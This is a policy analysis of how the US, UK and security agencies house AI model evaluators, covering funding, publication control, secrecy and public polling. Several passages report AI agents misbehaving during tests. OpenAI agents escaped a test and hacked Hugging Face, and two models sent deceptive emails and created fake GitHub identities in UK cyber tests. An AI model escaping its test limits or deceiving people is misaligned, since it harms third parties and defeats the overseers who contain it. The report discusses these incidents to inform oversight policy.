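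A better law would say what must happen when officials invoke security. It could require the office to publish a short verdict on every model by a fixed date and send the full report to Congress in secret. A named official would have to sign any decision to withhold the verdict. Officials could still abuse this exception, but they could no longer do so anonymously by telephone, leaving the public to find out from a newspaper. Bills in Congress would give the office a legal basis, but that alone would not require it to publish.

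A statute would probably have helped Burns less. Even a fixed term may not protect someone who has not finished joining, and the Supreme Court has weakened such protections.

Moving the office to the Department of Energy, or another department under the president, would not have blocked the order, because Cairncross could have given the same order there. A security agency would have kept the reports secret from the start. An independent agency would have had the best chance of refusing, but it would have needed companies' consent to test their models, and its head might have needed the president's goodwill to stay in the job.

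The joint report on Kimi K3 suggests that testing with another government offers a different kind of protection. If Washington had blocked the report, UK AISI could still have published its own results, since neither government controls the other's testers. This protection is weaker for American models, because the White House can ask American companies to withhold them from the British, as it did in September.

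## The UK evaluator inside the technology ministry, 2023 to 2026

UK AISI was part of an economic ministry for almost three years, until July 2026. Like its American counterpart, it had no statutory basis and no power over companies. But it had far more money, and leading developers credited it with finding flaws in their models while crediting the American office with none. An economic ministry can evidently house a strong evaluator or a weak one. Successive prime ministers also took an interest in the British office, and their interest may have mattered more than its ministry did.

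### A prime minister's project

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

DSIT was only slightly older than the taskforce. According to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, Sunak set it up earlier in 2023 to drive economic growth and make Britain a science and technology superpower. The ministry was too new to have much history with AI companies, so the taskforce's quick start was probably due more to Sunak's support and the funding than to DSIT.

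The AI Security Institute describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government" and lists backing from No. 10, the prime minister's office, among its resources. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that people like this usually take a pay cut to join, so they are probably attracted by the chance to test unreleased models with a lot of computing power. The institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. DSIT deserves some credit for that access because it was in charge of public AI computing, whereas an evaluator in the interior ministry would have had to ask another department for a share.

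### Money, staff and legal basis

The institute receives £66 million (about $89 million) a year and has more than 100 technical staff. The dollar figure uses the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026.

Reports of the gap between the British and American budgets differ because they count the American money differently. CAISSI's yearly appropriation is $10 million. The British budget is almost nine times that, though the AP story on ABC News puts it at about eight times. Transformer also counts half of CAISSI's two-year, $10 million technology loan, which raises the American total for 2026 to $15 million and cuts the ratio to just under six. The lower ratio is a better guide to what the two offices can do this year, but once the loan runs out, the higher ratio will better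 reflect what they can count on.

The gap between British and American funding will probably widen. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years. If it adds the money to the present budget evenly over three years, the institute will have £106 million a year, about 14 times the American appropriation.

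| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | DSIT until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | Commerce, through NIST |
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $89 million) | $10 million, plus $5 million from the loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of the British total |
| Founding statute | None | None |
| Flaws credited to it in company reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several | None |

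The British office has six times the money and more than three times the staff, which gives it up to twice as much money per person. Some of that money funds outside researchers, so the office doesn't necessarily pay its staff twice as much.

The British office has also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He took the post in September 2025 and still had the title in mid-2026. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had taken over as directors by November, when they wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Beaumont's temporary status does not seem to have delayed testing, perhaps because the chair and the senior scientists stayed.

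No Act of Parliament established the institute, so Burnham could move it out of DSIT by announcement, and he or a successor could move it back into an economic ministry the same way.

### What the testers have found

The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five leading models but identified them only by colour. Readers learned that some models' safeguards were easy to break, but not which companies had made those models. Later that year the institute began to name models, in joint tests with its American counterpart.

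The AI Security Institute now publishes on a wider range of subjects than CAISI does. In one of its studies of hacking ability, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With a smaller gap, American companies have a shorter lead, and governments have less time between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and anyone being able to download it. The institute has also published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests. Outsiders can therefore check some of its methods, which should help its credibility whatever they think of its parent department.

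The best public evidence of what the UK evaluator finds before a model's release comes from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that credit it with finding flaws, as Transformer noted. But the companies write these reports, and disclosing a flaw they have already fixed is good publicity. The reports cannot show how many flaws the companies left out or how serious those were.

CAISI's smaller budget alone might explain why the same reports don't credit it with finding any flaws. Suppose that the British testers found six of the listed flaws, and that the number of flaws an office finds is proportional to its budget. CAISI would then find one on average and, if flaws turn up at random, none about 37% of the time. The two offices also have an agreement to share research and testing, so a company may have credited the British with a flaw that both had seen.

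The two ministries' conflicts of interest differed as well. Nearly all the leading closed models come from American companies, so a bad test result harms British industry less than American industry. DSIT wanted those companies to invest in Britain, while the US Commerce Department wanted their products to dominate worldwide. The British record shows that an evaluator can do good work under a growth ministry when the conflict is fairly mild. The arrangement would face a harder test if Britain had a company like OpenAI.

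### Access to unreleased models

By the end of the Bletchley summit, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. In 2024, however, the Commons science committee reported that some developers had not given the institute this access, and it asked the next government to name any that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The companies' public promise and a friendly department, which supporters of economic ministries would want, were not enough to secure access from every developer.

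Britain's access to models before release improved later. ITPro's *Reports* quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as calling it "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States. That access also depends on the US government. Kelly reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before the British testers saw them.

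No company has publicly ended its cooperation since the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. This is mild evidence that companies do not much care whether an economic ministry houses the testers. But less than five months have passed, and the companies still deal with a minister responsible for growth. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee addressed a letter to the institute's minister, Narayan, as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the enlarged business ministry that took over much of DSIT's work.

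No British order like the American halt to publication has come to light either. This may be because ministers have not wanted to give one, since no law would have stopped them.

### The change of name

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

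Some people saw the change as a retreat. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took it as a sign that Britain would follow America in pursuing growth through innovation with little regulation. It reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech, and noted that Britain had declined that same week to sign an international declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI.

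The institute's research areas in mid-2026 suggest that the critics were partly right. They do not include bias, but they extend beyond crime and weapons to whether models behave as intended, whether people can control them if they don't, and how AI could influence people's opinions. The change also did not obviously favour industry, because a finding that a model helps with cyberattacks can hurt its maker at least as much as a finding that it is biased.

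The way the change happened is more worrying than its content. A minister altered the institute's stated focus in a speech, and he could have dropped the study of loss of control just as easily. If a founding statute had listed the institute's subjects, he would have needed Parliament's approval first.

### Ministers and the companies

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in its press release about the new name. He said he looked forward to exploring how the company's model, Claude, could improve public services, and he promised to keep working with the institute on evaluating AI. The ministry was thus presenting Anthropic both as a possible supplier to the government and as a company whose models the government tested.

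DSIT's ministers did not always separate evaluating AI from promoting growth either. In a written answer to an MP about the modelling of AI risks, Narayan said that the institute worked with national security experts to ensure that AI delivered on its potential for British growth (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, March 2026). Some of the institute's leaders also did both jobs. Jade Leung, who had earlier led a team at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. When she stepped down, Narayan praised her in the Cabinet Office announcement for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. An advantage of the arrangement was that Leung could take a bad test result straight to the prime minister, which few heads of testing laboratories can do.

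The government's financial ties to the companies grew after the institute had left DSIT. In the October 2026 package that gave the institute its extra £120 million, the Treasury also announced a laboratory to defend against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, three times the institute's yearly budget. The credits will not go to the institute and may cost the companies well under £200 million, but they give ministers one more reason not to offend two companies whose models the institute tests. Outsiders could look for an effect by checking whether the companies' next few reports list as many flaws found by the institute as before, though a fall could also mean the models had become safer.

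In September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan to complain about a different conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. Onwurah asked what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information. ARIA does not test AI models for the government, so her complaint was not about the institute. But it does show how small the circle of British AI advisers is, and moving the institute to another department would not enlarge it.

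No public evidence shows that any of these ties changed a test result, though they do give ministers a motive.

### Calls for legal powers

Parliament has criticised the institute more for weakness than for bias. In the same letter, Onwurah raised a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, but that the government replied that this was not the right approach.

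There was little sign of public demand for a statute in 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures on a petition to give the institute a legal basis and the authority to evaluate models before they reached the British market. That count was taken shortly after the petition opened, and before the alarming incidents of 2026.

The government's usual answer is that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said this when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said much the same in the House of Lords. In April 2026 Narayan added that the institute's role was to build evidence and inform government decisions. On this view, a medical regulator should judge a medical chatbot, and the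 institute should help by explaining the underlying model. Narayan told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and Transformer reports that it also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

Regulating AI at the point of use is a sensible way to deal with chatbots that give bad medical advice, but it would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident. The agents involved did their damage during a test, when there was no point of use and no regulator responsible for one. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks were now emerging earlier, during AI development. Even if there were a legal right to test every model before release, the tests could come too late for these risks.

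Ministers have become more open to legislation. ITPro reports that Narayan would consider a law requiring testing before release if it proved necessary. In an October speech, he compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, but it also supports giving them powers. The inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's permission, and Narayan's testers cannot do the equivalent with a model.

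The institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. It may worry about access, since engineers could become less candid with testers who could punish their company. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

A statute could give the institute power over companies or protect it from ministers, and both sides tend to confuse the two. A law that fixed the directors' terms and required them to publish their results would protect the institute without letting it give orders to developers. The government's case for regulating AI at the point of use is therefore not a reason to reject proposals that offer only this protection.

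### A warning from the Cabinet Office

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham the AI Security Institute letter. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham's office published the letter the next day and that he quoted it to a parliamentary committee.

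An evaluator that served the industry would not have written this letter. But the letter was a warning about AI in general, which is easier for a government to publish than a bad result for a company that has just promised it free credits. The letter also suited Burnham, who wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027. That interest is a reason to read the letter with some caution, much as a growth ministry's interest in reassurance would be.

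The institute wrote the letter after leaving DSIT, so its old ministry deserves neither credit nor blame for it. The letter is more useful for comparing Britain with the United States. In June 2026, officials close to the American president reportedly stopped his evaluator's reports, and in November the British prime minister read his evaluator's warning aloud. Both evaluators had come under the influence of the head of government's own staff, and the public heard what those leaders wanted it to hear. The institute had no legal right to publish the letter without Burnham, so the public might not have heard the warning if he had preferred to reassure investors that week.

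## Evaluation by security agencies

The American and British evaluators both needed politicians' permission to publish, but they normally published their work. A security agency, such as America's National Security Agency (NSA), normally keeps its work secret, which is part of the appeal of having one test models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026 the White House's cyber office was planning to have the Pentagon safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The following month, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, a leading role in testing how well models can hack.

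### The case for secrecy

Evaluators can better test whether a model could help with a serious attack if they know what serious attackers do. Intelligence agencies collect this information and often cannot share it with people who lack security clearances. An agency that has watched a foreign government break into power companies can check whether a model makes the hardest part of that work easier. A civilian tester has to guess which part was hardest, and may warn about a capability attackers have had for years.

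The test itself can also be sensitive. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) strongly criticises the order but accepts one reason for classifying a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), which is to stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. In biology, test questions could similarly reveal which parts of making a weapon experts consider hardest. Secrecy also prevents developers from training their models on the tasks, though a civilian evaluator can keep some of its tests private too.

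Security agencies also have buildings and networks designed to protect secrets, which matters because an unreleased model that is good at hacking is worth stealing. But the Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. The company's copy of the model remains a target too, however well the government secures its own access to the model.

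These arguments apply strongly to test tasks and methods of attack but less strongly to results. UK AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that two American models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models had sent deceptive emails and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the disclosure embarrassed the testers as well as the companies. The disclosure probably gave criminals little help, and it warned other testers about a mistake they could easily make.

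### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three cabinet members 60 days to build the classified tests: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of the agency that defends civilian networks). They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The Treasury, whose main concern is the economy, therefore helps to build the tests. The Commerce Department already had a testing office, but it is only consulted, and the order does not mention the office.

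The tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". If officials follow the text, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside them. A model whose hacking ability passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber-defence agency and others from the defence department, but NIST is not among those listed.

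The order is vaguer about who may share the results. Assessments can go to AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate. In his letter of 26 June, Senator Budd interprets the order as leaving that decision to the NSA's director. The wording fits better with the three departments that build the tests making the decision, because what the director determines is which models are covered. The Treasury and the homeland security department might be more willing than the NSA to share results, but three departments could also take longer to agree.

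Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait much longer. The government must follow rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and leaks by insiders.

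The order does not say what happens if a model does badly. It rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence, so a company could legally launch a model that alarmed the NSA unless the government used some other power. The government used such a power against Anthropic ten days after signing the order, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the review could miss dangers if developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. The order provides no new money and does not make clear which organisations should do much of the technical work.

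### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official suggested that it was unclassified but said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework on 4 August with those three and other invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

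*Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices review the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

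The limits on employees could be valuable because companies often use their own models for months before releasing them, which Nolan notes many earlier proposals overlooked. But outsiders cannot tell how strict the limits are or whether any company has accepted them.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government sent it 132 pages that month, which revealed very little. After Protect Democracy narrowed its request, the National Cyber Director's office said on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes them as the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 46 pages of messages telling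 AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early.

The office gave several reasons for its refusal, including "grave damage to national security", confidential business information and the privacy of advice to the president. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either someone classified the framework later or the official spoke imprecisely. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had separately requested the framework and called such decisions "textbook public records". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

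The NSA is not to blame for the refusal, which came from the White House cyber office. That office was also answering for the president's science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It is not a centre of testing expertise either. It has about 85 employees, and its director, Sean Cairncross, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cyber, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). The order classified the tests but not the framework of rules around them, so it was officials who extended the secrecy to the framework.

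The framework also provides some evidence about evaluators' access. Defenders of economic ministries predict that companies will be warier of security officials, but the largest American developers joined the discussions. The government also says it identified trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which presumably came from the developers. However, the developers may have cooperated because the recent export controls on Anthropic frightened them. Semafor reported a concern that smaller firms might stay away because nobody has told them what they would be agreeing to. Secrecy can therefore reduce an evaluator's access as well as its credibility.

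### What outsiders lose

A classified report may be very useful to a president, but it cannot help a hospital or an insurer that never sees it. If the NSA announced only that a model had passed, outsiders would have to trust both the agency's honesty and its choice of tests.

Other parts of government could check the NSA's work on the public's behalf. Some legislators can read classified reports, but Hickok notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditor. In an August 2026 letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority (U.S. Senate, 2026). Outside experts with security clearances would be a real safeguard, though the public would still have to trust their account of what they saw.

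Secrecy can also keep evaluation results from the people who need them to fix a model's flaws. Hickok warns that a model's own developers may not learn its results if they lack security clearances.

Secrecy also deprives researchers of data. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the secret framework with the response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. In August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. Other developers could learn from these publications why the safeguards had failed, but they cannot find out whether the government tests for the same behaviour. They may therefore duplicate its work or leave a gap that they assume it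 has filled. Protect Democracy was arguing its own case in court, but this point does not depend on the ruling.

Budd wanted to keep the advantages of both kinds of agency. His letter praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asks the White House to let it work alongside the civilian evaluator. He wanted the civilian evaluator to keep publishing, arguing that open findings benefit future researchers and that its work helps companies and outside research organisations monitor and understand advanced AI. But he asked for publication only "to the extent possible", without saying who should decide what is possible. If the NSA decides, the civilian evaluator may publish little more than it would inside a security agency.

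Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further and argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported. Her argument is persuasive for the rules and the general results, but a civilian agency would still need to keep some tests secret.

### An agency that may want the model

The NSA has its own mission conflict, because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps with both. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It may therefore be among the keenest users of a model while also judging how dangerous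 that model's hacking ability is.

An intelligence agency that evaluates AI models may also want to use them, which could distort its decisions in two ways. It has a reason to classify too many models as "covered", because the government can get covered models before anyone else. It also has a reason not to ask a company to remove an ability that the agency's own hackers would like to use. A ministry responsible for economic growth may be tempted to hide a product's dangers, whereas an intelligence agency may report them accurately to the president but prefer that they remain.

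No public evidence shows that the NSA has treated an AI model in either way, but such evidence would be hard to find because both the tests and the agency's use of the models are secret. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems, and the agency's past work on cryptography gives them some reason not to.

### The random number generator

NIST publishes standards for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and the NSA has long helped write them. One standard covered random number generators, which produce the secret keys. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read what they protect.

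In 2006 NIST recommended a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a back door, a secret way to predict its output. NIST continued to recommend the generator.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had indeed put a back door in the generator. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) notes that the reports also described a $250-million-a-year NSA programme whose aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial systems and influencing public standards. That month NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it removed it from its recommendations. An NSA official later called the agency's support for the generator "regrettable",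 according to an Ars Technica report listed by the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

NIST, a civilian science body, had endorsed something it had not checked well enough, and its reputation suffered. In 2014 its visiting committee, the successor to the outside committee that had defended Allen Astin in 1953, recommended that NIST employ enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

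One proven case of sabotage casts doubt on everything else an agency has contributed. Suppose that in 2012 a reader thought it 90% likely that the NSA never sabotaged standards and 10% likely that it sabotaged a quarter of those it worked on. The reader would then have put the chance that it had sabotaged any particular one of those standards at 2.5%. Learning of one sabotaged standard would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance for each of the others to 25%, even though nobody had found anything wrong with them.

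### The unexplained seeds

The doubts spread to NIST's elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic. Each curve depends on constants. To show that nobody had picked them for a hidden purpose, the designers produced them by running a starting number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Sceptics pointed out that someone could have tried many seeds and kept those that produced a curve with a secret weakness.

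In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could explain five of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. He wrote in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that the seeds were rumoured to come from English sentences, but that Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who picked them, had died earlier that year.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model took under half an hour to trace the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, October 2026) reproduces the result, which makes a back door in the curves much less plausible.

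The NSA therefore seems to have been innocent this time, but people had suspected it for decades. Publishing a short note on how it made the seeds would probably have prevented most of the suspicion, and would not have revealed any intelligence secrets. By the time the suspicion became serious, such a note was much harder to write. AI evaluators in security agencies should record their methods while the people who chose them are still available, even if they can publish the records only years later.

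However, the doubts had a limited practical effect. The curves stayed in wide use, though NIST eventually approved alternatives designed outside the government. Most users of cryptography rely on whatever their software provides and have never heard of the dispute. The NSA mainly lost the trust of specialists and privacy campaigners, and perhaps of foreign governments. A secretive AI evaluator might likewise lose the trust of experts long before most users noticed.

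### The TRAINS taskforce

A civilian evaluator can also draw on secret knowledge without joining a security agency. In November 2024 the American evaluator, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Department of Defense, including the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop new tests and assess risks together in fields including cyberattacks and nuclear, chemical and biological security. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

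When security agencies evaluate models under a civilian chair, the details of a test can stay secret while its result is reported. A nuclear laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about weapons is correct without telling the public why, and the chair can then report whether the model failed. A company would also deal with a single office instead of separate requests from four departments.

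But a chair with a budget of $10 million a year has little power over the Pentagon, so the members probably contribute only when it suits them. NIST's announcement also does not explain who decides what the taskforce can publish. The June 2026 order then had the NSA's director decide which models are covered and reduced NIST to an adviser. Officials stopped the civilian office's reports on American models at about the same time, so leading the taskforce evidently did little to protect the office's right to publish.

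Britain has had more success with a mixed model. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and AISI's former interim director came from GCHQ. Despite these ties, AISI published the 19 unauthorised actions. According to LawAI, Germany plans to have its cyber-defence agency cover the security of advanced models and its network regulator cover their safety. But the government decision behind the plan seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, so, like the American order, it could leave other dangers with less attention. A German official has since suggested that the institution will have a broader role.

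The Dual_EC_DRBG dispute suggests a further rule for mixed models. A civilian evaluator that publishes a finding based on a security agency's evidence should tell readers whether its own staff could check that evidence. Otherwise it lends its reputation to work it may not understand, as NIST did in 2006. Checking such evidence requires civilian testers with security clearances and enough expertise to disagree with the NSA. An office as small as the American one may struggle to provide them in every field the taskforce covers.

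## What the public, companies and lawmakers want

Most Americans want someone besides the developer to test powerful AI models, and most would make the tests compulsory. Pollsters have rarely asked which part of the government should run them. Companies and lawmakers have been more specific. For example, a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would keep the American evaluator inside NIST.

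### Who should test

In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technological competition, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The figures add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one answer. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government, so the preference for experts does not show opposition to government testing.

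Polling that favours independent experts leaves open who those experts would work for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling that favours them over direct government testing, and argues for private auditors, who can pay more than a government agency and expand faster. Fathom's *New Poll* likewise found that Americans of both parties made independent expertise a priority, while state lawmakers were considering independent verification of AI products. But someone who asks for independent experts could mean a private auditor, who may depend on the developer for fees; a NIST scientist, who depends on a minister for a job; or a university professor, who may need a company's permission to see the model.

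Surveys about institutions have mostly offered broad choices too. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* gave 2,000 American adults six options for managing powerful AI, including the US government, a private company and a public-private partnership. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a cross-national experiment, asked people to choose between pairs of proposals that differed, among other things, in whether public authorities regulated companies or companies regulated themselves. A commerce department and an independent agency would both count as government in these studies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger AI rules, people's top three choices to decide how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. A testing office in a growth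 ministry doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

When Gallup asked respondents to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. But 79% also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have held both views, so many voters would probably recognise the commerce secretary's conflict between these goals.

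### Whether testing should be compulsory

For *AI Toplines* (2026), the policy group AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The survey described the government's tests of unreleased models and gave an argument on each side. 59% of respondents supported the tests, 23% opposed them and 18% were unsure. When AIPI then asked which kind of review they preferred, 65% chose mandatory review before release and 22% chose a voluntary system like the present American one.

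Republican voters gave similar answers. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked 750 of them how to oversee advanced AI (ARI, 2026). Of these, 71% chose legally required independent testing and 17% chose voluntary testing by companies. A less neutral question set a remark by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, about letting the private sector "cook" against Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe". Bessent won by 71% to 12%, which may reflect the phrasing more than voters' views on policy.

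Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found even larger majorities among 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June: 89% would require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. These figures probably overstate the strength of opinion, because the published results count everyone as either supporting or opposing each rule. AIPI let people say they were unsure and told them what critics thought, so its figure of about two thirds is a better guide to how much support a compulsory test would have in a real political debate.

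Verasight also found that 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety test results. Those respondents would presumably expect the government to publish its results too, though the question was only about companies.

### Belief and party loyalty

Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, the government or Anthropic. More than half did not know enough to answer, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Republicans chose the government by 38% to 9%. In AIPI's survey, too, Republicans supported government testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, though the groups were small enough that the gap could be due to chance. Democrats usually favor regulation more than Republicans do, but some respondents may have been thinking about which president's officials would run the tests.

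The Environmental Protection Agency defended spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden. In an experiment with 5,566 people, researchers gave everyone the same scientific arguments but varied which administration they attributed them to. When it was the administration of the party people opposed, support for spraying fell by 26%, trust in the agency's evaluation also fell, and donations to a group that opposed the spraying rose by 15%. On average, people were still willing to pay as much for citrus products.

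The researchers' results suggest that any evaluator under a president will lose some credibility with the other party's voters. The loss is probably greater if the evaluator's staff answer to the White House. The researchers varied the president but not the department, so their results can't show whether people would believe the Energy Department more readily than the Commerce Department.

### Why companies want a stronger evaluator

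AI companies have supported an evaluator in the Commerce Department since at least 2024. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that urged Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis. In March 2025, Anthropic advised the new administration to preserve the institute. OpenAI proposed making Commerce, perhaps through a redesigned institute, the single point of contact between companies and the federal government. Under its proposal, companies that took part would be protected from state laws on the security of advanced models.

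Companies have good reasons to want the government's expertise. An evaluator that works with the national laboratories can check a model's answers about nuclear weapons, something a developer cannot easily do itself. Government testers have also already found flaws in OpenAI's systems.

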